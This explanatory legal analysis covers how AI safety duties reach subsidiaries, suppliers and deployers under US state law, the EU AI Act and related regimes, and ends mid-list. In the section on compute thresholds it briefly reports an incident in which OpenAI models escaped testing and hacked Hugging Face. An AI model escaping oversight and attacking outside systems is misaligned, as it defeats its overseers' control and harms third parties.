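# How AI safety obligations pass through corporate groups and supply chains

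## Companies, corporate groups and AI supply chains: the legal starting point

An AI safety obligation is a duty to find, reduce or report the harm that an artificial intelligence system can do. Laws, supervisors and contracts place these duties on particular companies. For example, a developer must test its model, or a bank must keep a person in charge of an automated decision. But few AI systems are the work of one company. One firm trains a model, another runs it on its servers, another builds a product around it, and another uses the product on its customers or staff. Some of these firms belong to the same corporate group (a parent company and the companies it controls), and many are in different countries. A handful of legal rules, most of them much older than AI, determine whether a duty on one firm also binds the others.

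AI safety obligations take seven main forms. Risk assessment means working out whom a system could hurt, and how, before anyone relies on it. Testing checks whether the system behaves as intended. Documentation records how it works and where it fails, for regulators and for the companies that build on it. Incident reporting means telling an authority or a customer that something has gone wrong. Security keeps outsiders from stealing or tampering with the model. Human oversight gives a person the means to step in, and use restrictions forbid certain uses. An AI company's duties on copyright, tax or competition are separate.

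The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains versions of most of these duties. Some are not yet in force. The rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators postponed these rules in 2026, and the Parliament's research service then updated its timeline. Banking and data protection law add more duties, and a company can also take one on by contract or public promise.

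### Why a duty on one company does not bind the next

The law treats a company as a person separate from its shareholders, a principle called separate legal personality. The company owns its property, signs its contracts and owes its debts. Shareholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose what they put in but normally do not have to pay what the company owes. The classic English case dates from 1897. Aron Salomon, a boot maker, had turned his business into a company and held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. After the company became insolvent, the House of Lords ruled unanimously that its creditors could not collect from Salomon, because the debts were the company's.

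The rule is the same when the shareholder is itself a company. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. A trial court had agreed, largely because CPC chose the subsidiary's board and filled its top posts with CPC officials. The Supreme Court held that this kind of control was not enough, but that a parent can be liable if it misuses the subsidiary, typically for fraud, or runs the plant itself. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *United States* (2021) explains that the threshold is just as high for foreign subsidiaries.

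A law that requires a US developer to report incidents does not by itself impose any duty on its Irish subsidiary, and a duty on the subsidiary does not by itself bind the parent. Some laws expressly treat a group as one unit. The parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors and have them adopt the parent's safety policy, but company law alone does not require it to.

Contracts have a similar limit. Article 1199 of the French Civil Code, in the translation commissioned by the French Ministry of Justice, reads: "A contract creates obligations only as between the parties." English law starts from the same rule, called privity. Article 1204 of the French code covers promises that an outsider will do something, which are common in supply chains. Suppose a software firm promises a bank that the developer of the underlying model will report any fault within a day, but the developer never agreed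 to this. If the developer doesn't report a fault, the bank may be able to get damages from the software firm, but it has no claim on the developer under that contract.

A contract can, however, give a right to someone who did not sign it. Under Articles 1205 and 1206, the developer could promise the software firm that it will warn the bank directly, and the bank could then demand the warning. But the developer and the software firm cannot impose a duty on the bank without its agreement.

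National borders also limit how a state can enforce its laws. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that Turkey could prosecute a French ship's officer after a fatal collision on the high seas. Under the judgment, a state's laws may attach consequences to events abroad, but the state may not use its power inside another's borders without permission. Serdy (2026) wrote that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval, but its limit on enforcement abroad has lasted. That limit matters for AI companies because a law can cover a foreign developer even though the officials who enforce it cannot enter the developer's offices abroad without permission.

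A British bribery investigation shows how a national border can limit an authority's power to get documents from a corporate group. The Serious Fraud Office was investigating the UK subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American company, and served a notice on the parent demanding documents that it held outside the UK. The parent had UK subsidiaries but no fixed place of business in the country, according to the UK Supreme Court's page for the case (2021). The High Court thought a "sufficient connection" with the UK was enough. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), holding that the power did not extend to documents that a foreign company holds abroad, as the law firm Dechert reported in *Stop in the name of the Law* (2021). The ruling concerned one section of one statute, and a legislature can write a wider power. Still, an AI regulator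 investigating a local subsidiary would face much the same problem if the test results were on the parent's servers overseas.

### The links of an AI supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) define the chain as a network of organisations, in which one is upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work materially depends on. They call it a network because the links branch and loop back. A company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in the next, and user data often flows back to improve the model. Starting from 36 model developers, their software collected more than 13,000 public documents and used a language model to identify who supplies, funds or owns whom. After filtering, this gave 37,472 links among 4,520 organisations. A hand check of 50 entries confirmed 45 in full. The bigger weakness is that companies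 keep many of their deals private, so public documents leave them out.

Five positions on that map matter most for safety duties:

- The developer trains the model.
- The cloud host supplies the computers on which it runs.
- The integrator builds the model into a product for a particular purpose.
- The deployer uses that product in its own work.
- The user is the person at the keyboard, such as a loan officer.

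Beyond the user there is often somebody who never touches the system, such as the applicant whose loan it scores.

Legal categories only partly match this list. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, so a developer and an integrator can be providers of different things. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the companies with duties under the Act into model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers. These categories leave out the cloud host, but *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) includes it as the "infrastructure host", which supplies hardware, networks and storage to whoever runs programs on them. A company that keeps its own machines on its own premises is its own host.

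A company's position also depends on what it is doing at the time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats the party that used the system as its deployer. But if a provider leaks users' inputs or trains on them, the study counts the provider as the deployer for that processing.

A corporate group can hold several positions in the AI supply chain at once. Google, for example, develops models, rents out cloud computing and sells finished products. A single position can also be split between sister companies, with one training the model and another selling it. When Cen and colleagues counted organisations, they merged Google DeepMind, Google and the parent company, Alphabet, because there is no definitive way to decide whether DeepMind should appear separately or under one of the other two. A court instead asks which company trained the model, which one signed the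 contract and which one sold the product.

A link between two companies can also run through a third that neither controls. In one entry on the map, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. If OpenAI wanted ByteDance to follow a safety rule, its most direct route would be through Microsoft.

### One warning, followed from company to company

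An invented chain of six companies makes the problem easier to see.

- The US developer trains a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks.
- Its Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with European customers.
- A US cloud company runs the model on its servers under a contract with the developer.
- A German software firm buys access to the model from the Irish subsidiary and builds a system that scores loan applicants.
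- A French bank buys that system and uses it to help decide who gets a loan.
- The bank's Brazilian subsidiary scores its own applicants with the same system. It logs in through the bank's account and has no contract with the German firm.

Suppose the developer's testers find that the model misreads bank statements with irregular income. It estimates that a freelancer who averages 3,000 euros a month earns only 1,900. Because of such errors, the bank turns down people who could have repaid, and someone ought to warn it.

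The developer needs to tell its Irish subsidiary about the fault, because European customers deal with that company. The two are connected by ownership, and whether the developer must send the message depends on the group's internal rules. The cloud company needs a separate notice under the hosting contract, or it will keep running the faulty version. The Irish subsidiary then needs to tell the German firm. The AI Act helps here because it requires a model's provider to give documentation to firms that build on the model. Teichmann describes this as an information pipeline whose value depends on the quality and completeness of the documentation. The two firms would need to settle in their contract how many days the Irish company has to pass on a fault discovered after the sale.

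The German firm then has to tell the bank, under another contract that may define "fault" differently. Finally, the bank has to tell its Brazilian subsidiary. For this step it again relies on ownership, but the subsidiary has different supervisors.

That makes five legal links, three of them contracts and two of them ownership ties. Four of the five have to work in sequence for news from the developer's testers to reach a loan officer in São Paulo. If each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the news would arrive about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and a real one could be better or much worse, but the probabilities multiply in the same way for any chain of this kind.

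The message may also never be sent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated company may not learn of risks that its suppliers created, and each fits the example. The developer may know about the fault but not disclose it for commercial reasons. Its testers may see only a small drop in accuracy on tables of figures, without knowing that anyone uses the model to score loans. In the worst case, the fault may appear only when the model processes bank statements in the German firm's format, so that neither company could find it alone and the bank's customers are the first to encounter it.

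In that last case the warning has to travel the other way, from the bank to the German firm, then to the Irish subsidiary and the developer. A clause that obliges the German firm to warn the bank does not oblige the bank to warn the German firm, so each direction needs its own wording. Older industries have routines for handling failures, such as part numbers and recalls. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the conventional practices that let companies identify, isolate and correct failures easily. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that spreading the work over many firms also blurs who is responsible for what, so each company in the example could sincerely believe that the warning was another's job.

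### How a duty can reach another company

Lawmakers, supervisors and companies have eight main ways of getting a duty past these limits:

- ownership, where a law counts a parent and its subsidiaries together or a parent imposes its policy on the group;
- legal role, where a law gives each company in the chain duties of its own;
- regulated customers, such as banks that must demand certain things of their suppliers;
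- contracts, including clauses that a supplier must repeat to its own suppliers or customers;
- cloud hosting, where the host sets conditions for whoever uses its servers;
- licences, which accompany a model that anyone can download;
- voluntary extension, where a company follows one country's rules in others as well;
- liability, where a court makes one company pay for harm in which another had a part.

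## Corporate groups: when the law counts a parent and its subsidiaries together

Legislators have made three kinds of exception for corporate groups to the rule that each company answers only for itself. A law can add up the revenue of a parent and its subsidiaries to decide whether one of them is big enough to have duties. It can base the maximum fine for one member on the turnover of the whole group. Or it can require the parent itself to prevent harm in its subsidiaries. Counting a parent's revenue or turnover does not by itself give the parent a safety duty, though the word "affiliate" in a statute can easily give that impression.

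### Whose revenue counts in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

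The Act uses two tests, one of computing and one of revenue, to decide which companies have duties. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training through rewards). A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. A "large" frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The Act has no similar clause that adds up affiliates' computing.

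Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using its models internally.

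The revenue test also determines whom the state can fine. The Act's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with revenue below the threshold still breaks the law if it conceals an incident, but the penalty clause does not cover it.

New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same tests as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, counting affiliates, and notes an exemption for accredited universities doing academic research. *New York Finalizes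 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it also covers developers based elsewhere if their models are deployed or operate there.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026. The Department of Financial Services runs the portal and will oversee incident reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A similar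 law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

### A subsidiary with no revenue and a rich parent

Suppose a parent company with $20 billion in annual revenue sets up a research subsidiary in California. The subsidiary has no customers and no income. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the parent sells access to it.

The subsidiary meets the compute test because it did the training. Based on its own revenue alone, it would be an ordinary frontier developer, with the lighter duties and no penalty. But the Act adds the parent's $20 billion in revenue to the subsidiary's zero, which makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer. Without that clause, a group could avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue.

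The subsidiary now has to publish the framework, follow it and report incidents. Whether the parent has the same duties depends on the phrase "initiated the training", which the Act does not define. If the parent's board ordered the training run, chose its size and paid for it, California's attorney general could argue that the parent initiated it and is a frontier developer too. If the subsidiary's managers decided on the run and the parent only covered their general budget, that argument is much weaker. The parent would then be only an affiliate whose revenue counted.

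The way the group sells the model also makes it uncertain whether the subsidiary owes a transparency report. A developer owes one when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. In this group the subsidiary gives the model to its parent, which offers it to the public, and the Act doesn't define "third party" either. A court would probably reject a claim that the subsidiary never released a model it built for the public, but the missing definition would give the group's lawyers some basis for making it.

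A group could also split the training itself. If one subsidiary trained a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company continued the training with another 5 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. Read literally, the definition of a frontier developer would cover neither company, because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than the threshold amount. The parent may again be the one that initiated the training, which would close the gap if a court accepted that argument. This is a reading of the text, and no group is known to have tried splitting training this way. But the revenue clause covers affiliates, which suggests that the legislature could have written the compute clause to cover them too.

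In the invented chain from a US developer to a Brazilian bank, SB 53 applies only to the developer, and only if its model is over the compute threshold. The Irish subsidiary's sales help push the group past $500 million, but the subsidiary has no duties under the Act because it trained nothing. The fault in the example, a model that understates freelancers' incomes, harms people who need a loan, but it would not count as a critical safety incident. The Act's definition covers events such as a model's loss of control causing death or injury. The bank would have to learn of the fault some other way.

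### Models that fall under the compute line

A group's wealth matters under these laws only after one of its members has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Kaplan's operation counts include reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that too, so his counts can be compared with the law's threshold.

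Models below the threshold are not frontier models under the California law, however capable they are. The developer need not publish transparency reports for them or report incidents that involve them, though the Act encourages it to report incidents. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, and a commenter on that post thought Anthropic's largest models were probably above it. But the duties to report and to publish a framework apply only to frontier models, so the same company can have both regulated and unregulated models.

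Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also thinks that a trigger of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models if used alone, and that it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expected that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

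Lowering the compute threshold tenfold would bring in more models for a while. The affiliate clause would also matter more often, because more small developers would meet the compute test and their owners' revenue would then determine which of them had the heavier duties. But if developers keep getting more out of each operation, they will eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the review has to weigh, including whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Compute is hard for outsiders to check because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret. Group revenue is easier to check, at least for listed companies, but it is a poor guide to what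 a model can do.

### The undertaking: group turnover and the size of a fine

EU competition law developed the concept of an "undertaking", an economic unit that may consist of several companies with separate legal personality. A parent and its subsidiary form one undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over how the subsidiary behaves on the market. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that regulators may presume such influence where the parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary's shares, though the parent can try to prove otherwise.

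The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets an authority fine an undertaking up to 4% of its total worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) refers readers to competition law for the meaning of "undertaking". Two judgments have settled how this applies to corporate groups.

*Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) began when Berlin's data protection authority fined a large German landlord about 14.5 million euros for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. A German court stopped the case because the authority had not attributed the breach to a particular manager. The Court of Justice held that an authority may fine the company directly, as long as the breach was intentional or negligent. It also explained that the concept of an "undertaking" is used to calculate the maximum fine, not to determine who committed the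 breach. The data protection duties belong to the company that decided how to use the data.

*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had failed to delete the data of at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, taking the whole group's turnover into account. The first court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. A higher Danish court asked the Court of Justice which turnover counted. The Court of Justice held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. In choosing the actual fine, a court must also consider the undertaking's real economic capacity, because a fine that is significant for a furniture chain may be trivial to the group that owns it. The gravity and duration of the breach, among other things, still limit the amount, however large the group is.

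The AI Act uses the same technique, but its wording is inconsistent. Article 99, which covers most breaches involving AI systems, caps fines at a fixed sum or, "if the offender is an undertaking", a percentage of its total worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of "their" annual total worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but does not use the word "undertaking".

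To see how much the difference changes the maximum fine, suppose the US developer's Irish subsidiary starts selling a hiring tool under its own name, built on the parent's model. The subsidiary's turnover is 40 million euros, and the group's is 20 billion. The maximum under Article 99 is the larger of the fixed sum and the percentage, which gives the following results.

| Breach | Rule | Ceiling on the subsidiary's own turnover | Ceiling on the group's turnover |
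|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practice | €35m or 7% | €35m | €1.4bn |
| Most other duties | €15m or 3% | €15m | €600m |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% | €7.5m | €200m |

The percentages hardly matter if an authority counts only the subsidiary's own turnover, because 3% of 40 million euros is 1.2 million, far below the fixed 15 million. For most duties, 3% of turnover exceeds 15 million euros only when turnover is above 500 million, so counting the group's turnover matters only for groups above that size.

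The Act gives small and medium-sized enterprises the lower of the two amounts instead. An independent company with the same 40 million euros in turnover and fewer than 250 staff would face a ceiling of 1.2 million euros for the same breach. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise adds in the staff and turnover of linked companies, so the Irish subsidiary cannot claim this treatment and could face a maximum of 600 million euros.

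A court that followed the reasoning in *ILVA* would probably count the whole group's turnover under Article 99 of the AI Act, because that article closely follows the GDPR's formula. However, the Act doesn't define "undertaking" and, unlike the GDPR, has no recital that points to competition law. Article 101 is harder to predict. If the provider of a model is the parent company, its own turnover may be most of the group's anyway. If the provider is a research subsidiary with no revenue, a literal reading of "their" turnover caps the fine at 15 million euros, whereas counting a group turnover of 20 billion would raise the cap to 600 million. The Commission has a strong argument that the purpose of the fines requires counting the group, since a group could otherwise limit its exposure by choosing which subsidiary puts its name on the model. A provider would answer that a penalty clause should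 not be read beyond its words, and that legislators who wrote "undertaking" in Article 99 could have written it in Article 101.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to add a daily penalty for operators that ignore certain orders. The limit is 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover per day, and the text again leaves unclear whose turnover counts. The limit would be about 5,500 euros a day for the Irish company and about 2.7 million for the group. At the lower rate, a subsidiary might pay the penalty until the investigation ends rather than comply. Whichever figure applies, the authority still has to collect the money, which is harder when the assets are abroad.

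### One supervisor for a model and a system from the same undertaking

Article 75 of the AI Act uses "undertaking" for a different purpose, to determine which authority supervises a product. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. This division causes problems when one group makes both, because a defect in a hiring tool may come from the underlying model, and each authority would have only part of the information.

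The amended Article 75(1), in force since 27 July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over an AI system that runs on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or providers "forming part of the same undertaking", developed both. The Irish subsidiary's hiring tool falls under this rule because the subsidiary's parent made the model. The German software firm's credit-scoring system runs on the same model, but a national authority supervises it because the firm and the US developer have different owners.

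Some systems remain under other authorities even if one undertaking made both the model and the system. The exceptions are products under the EU's product safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. For example, a bank that built its own credit-scoring system on its own model could remain under its financial supervisor.

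The AI Office can also supervise a deployer, but only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. If the Irish company uses the hiring tool to recruit its own staff, the AI Office supervises that use. If an unrelated employer in Lyon buys the tool, the French authorities supervise its use, and the AI Office cannot order the employer to change how it treats applicants.

The rule puts one authority in charge of the case but keeps the companies' duties separate. The Irish subsidiary is the provider of the hiring tool, so it must meet the Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems once they apply in December 2027. The parent provides the model and has the duties the Act sets for model providers. If the Irish company skips its risk assessment, the parent has not breached the Act, although the parent's turnover may raise the maximum fine for the Irish company.

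The group does gain or lose a single investigator that can see both sides. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office must report serious incidents to it, and it passes the information to the national authority. The AI Office can order companies to give access to their systems and to keep documents. It can also inspect business premises in the Union, but not elsewhere, and examine records there in any medium. An inspector in Dublin could therefore look at test results on the subsidiary's computers. Results that exist only on the parent's servers in the United States raise the problem that defeated British investigators in the KBR case, though the AI Office can also demand information by formal decision and fine the company for an incomplete answer.

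A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the positions of the Council, which represents the national governments, and the Parliament when negotiations began in April. The Council wanted the phrase "same undertaking", which is in the final text, and a long list of exceptions for sectors in which national authorities already had a role. It also wanted judicial authorisation for inspections where national law requires it. The Parliament preferred "group of undertakings", with exceptions mainly for products under sectoral laws and for critical infrastructure. It also wanted to require the AI Office to coordinate with data protection authorities.

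The Council got its wording and most of what it wanted on the exceptions. The wording usually makes no difference, because a wholly owned subsidiary belongs to both the group and the undertaking. It could matter when a subsidiary is only partly owned. The GDPR defines a "group of undertakings" as a controlling undertaking and the undertakings it controls. If the US developer held 60% of a firm that set its own prices, hired its own managers and ignored the developer's advice, the firm might belong to the developer's group but not to its undertaking, because the developer would have the power to control the firm but would not use it. A national authority would then supervise the firm's products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the rule as covering providers in "the same corporate group", which is a fair summary for most companies but broader than the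 text.

### A parent's own duty to watch its subsidiaries

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) goes further than any of these rules because it requires the parent to act. A large company must look for actual and potential harm to human rights and the environment in its own operations, its subsidiaries' operations, and parts of its supply chain, then prevent or end what it finds. The directive does not mention AI safety, but the rights it protects include privacy and equal treatment at work, both of which an AI system can violate.

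Legislators narrowed the directive in early 2026. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than 1.5 billion euros in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and 450 million euros. It also applies to non-EU companies with more than 1.5 billion euros in turnover inside the EU. Companies must comply from July 2029. The amendments removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so whether a victim can sue the parent depends on national law. They also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover.

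The directive uses group figures in all three ways. A parent that is too small on its own is still covered if its group passes the thresholds, and its penalty depends on consolidated turnover. A parent can also carry out the due diligence for its subsidiaries. But the directive's main requirement is the parent's own duty, which covers subsidiaries in any country.

If the French bank's group is large enough, the bank will have to check from 2029 whether its Brazilian subsidiary's use of the credit-scoring system violates people's privacy in Brazil, and act if it does, even though the subsidiary is a separate legal person. It is harder to say whether this duty covers the wrongly low income estimates, because the directive's main list of rights includes equal treatment at work but not fair access to credit. Rights outside that list count only under stricter conditions, including that the company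 could reasonably have foreseen the violation.

The directive covers much less of what the US developer's customers do. After a sale, it applies only to the distribution, transport and storage of products on the company's behalf, so the developer would not have to investigate what the German firm or the French bank did with its model. It would have to examine its Irish subsidiary, which is probably the least risky company in the chain. Since 2017, France has had a similar law that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm from their subsidiaries, including foreign ones.

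### Grok in 2026: one chatbot, two companies, four authorities

A scandal over sexual deepfakes showed why it matters which company in a group a law names. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has belonged to the same group as the social network X since 2025. People can publicly ask Grok for pictures through its account on X, and xAI also offers it as a separate service. In early January 2026, there were widespread reports that people were using Grok on X to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children.

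On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides X (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The Act applies to foreign companies that provide social networks to British users. X's provider must assess the risk of illegal content, try to prevent users from encountering it and take it down quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

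xAI was a different matter. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. In Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, the regulator explained that a chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, if it doesn't search several websites or databases, and if it cannot produce pornography. Even for chatbots that do fall under the Act, images made without a web search are in general outside it unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other through the service. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering a case against xAI over something narrower, whether the service used proper age checks to keep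 children away from pornography.

Common ownership did not extend X's duties to the standalone service. The same model could make the same picture in both places, but on X it became content that one user shared with others, while in the standalone service only the user who requested the picture saw it. The Act lets Ofcom hold a parent jointly liable for a provider's breach, but the standalone service had no duty to breach. A rule that counted the whole group's revenue would not have helped either, because it could only have raised the fine for a breach by X.

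On 14 October, Ofcom dropped the children's duties from its investigation of X without making any finding on them. It had noticed that, in certain circumstances, pornography behind X's age gates remained visible to accounts that had not proved their users were adults, and X's provider fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom can return to those duties if new information emerges. It continued to investigate illegal content, which includes the deepfakes. Ofcom said the age-gate problem had no direct connection to the reports about Grok, so narrowing the case did not mean it thought X had handled the deepfakes well.

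The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could reach further into the group. It is investigating both X and xAI over the development and deployment of Grok. It is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images made with people's data. Data protection law applies to whoever decides how to use personal data, so it doesn't matter that the standalone chatbot is not a social network. But the regulator has to frame the harm as a misuse of data.

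The European Commission's case looks more like Ofcom's. It opened on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the issue is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its platform in the EU, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before doing so. X would have the same duties if it had bought the chatbot from an unrelated company. The case puts pressure on xAI only indirectly, because its sister company X may have to restrict or remove Grok.

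The EU has since filled part of the gap that Ofcom described. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers providers whose systems are intended for this, and those whose systems foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. It applies even if the provider's chatbot is not a social network.

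The AI Office would supervise Grok both as a standalone service and inside X. The standalone service qualifies because it runs on a model from the same company. Article 75 separately gives the AI Office authority over AI systems inside very large online platforms such as X, whoever made them. A breach of the ban carries the AI Act's highest maximum fine, 7% of the undertaking's worldwide turnover. To set a fine, the Commission would have to decide which of the businesses around xAI belong to that undertaking.

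## The EU AI Act: duties assigned by each company's role

Rules that treat a corporate group as one unit don't apply between companies with different owners, such as the Irish subsidiary and the German firm, or the German firm and the French bank. The AI Act assigns duties to such companies by role, based on what each does with an AI model or system. A company can therefore take on heavier duties by changing what it does, sometimes without noticing.

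In the chain, the US developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The German firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The French bank is the deployer of that system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the bank's loan officers are not separate deployers, because they are employees acting on the bank's instructions.

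### Companies outside the Union

A provider that puts a model or system on the EU market has to comply with the Act no matter where it is based, and a provider outside the Union may also need a representative inside it. A deployer has to comply if it is in the Union. Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers of an AI system when someone uses its output in the Union. Otherwise, as one of the recitals explains, an EU company could avoid the Act by hiring a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system abroad and send back the results.

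Read literally, the rule would cover many companies that have no business in Europe, because AI output crosses borders easily. The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2026, narrow it for the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and labelling deepfakes. A foreign provider that does not offer its system in the Union has no such duties merely because of "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use". For example, if someone in Ohio makes a picture with an American app that doesn't serve Europe and emails it to a cousin in Belgium, the app's maker has no duties under Article 50. A foreign deployer has these duties only if it foresaw that the output would circulate in the Union. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists this among the commercially significant changes from the May draft.

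The limit is fairly narrow, because the European Commission treats posting a deepfake on the open internet as authorising its distribution in the Union. A foreign advertiser that publishes one on its website therefore cannot argue that it did not intend to reach Europeans. Authorities can still find the output itself non-compliant. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts and cover only Article 50. The same words in Article 2 determine whether a foreign company has high-risk duties, and a court might well apply a similar test there, since the recital refers to output that a company intends for use in the Union.

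The Brazilian subsidiary scores Brazilians for loans in Brazil, so nobody uses the output in the Union and the Act does not cover it. But if it sends every score to Paris, where the bank uses them to decide how much capital to hold against bad loans, the output is used in the Union with the subsidiary's knowledge. The subsidiary could then be a deployer under the Act.

The bank might also be the deployer in São Paulo. Under the guidelines, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and how to use it, even without technical control. The Commission applies this to corporate groups as well. If the head office in Paris orders the subsidiary to use the German system and sets the cut-off score, the bank has probably taken that responsibility. Because it is established in the Union, it would then have a deployer's duties towards Brazilian applicants. If the subsidiary's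 own managers chose the system, the bank would not have those duties.

The output rule covers AI systems but not models, which can reach Europe inside another company's product. Suppose the US developer licenses its model to a Toronto software firm, which builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in Spain. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on model providers, the model is on the EU market once the app is, and the developer is its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of the model in the EU. If the Toronto firm then sells the app in Spain anyway, it becomes the model's provider and would have to document how the model was trained, though it did not train the model and may never have seen the data.

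### What a model provider must tell the firms that build on its model

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model, and to keep it up to date. The provider has to supply it without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The documentation covers:

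- the tasks the developer intends the model for, and its acceptable use policy;
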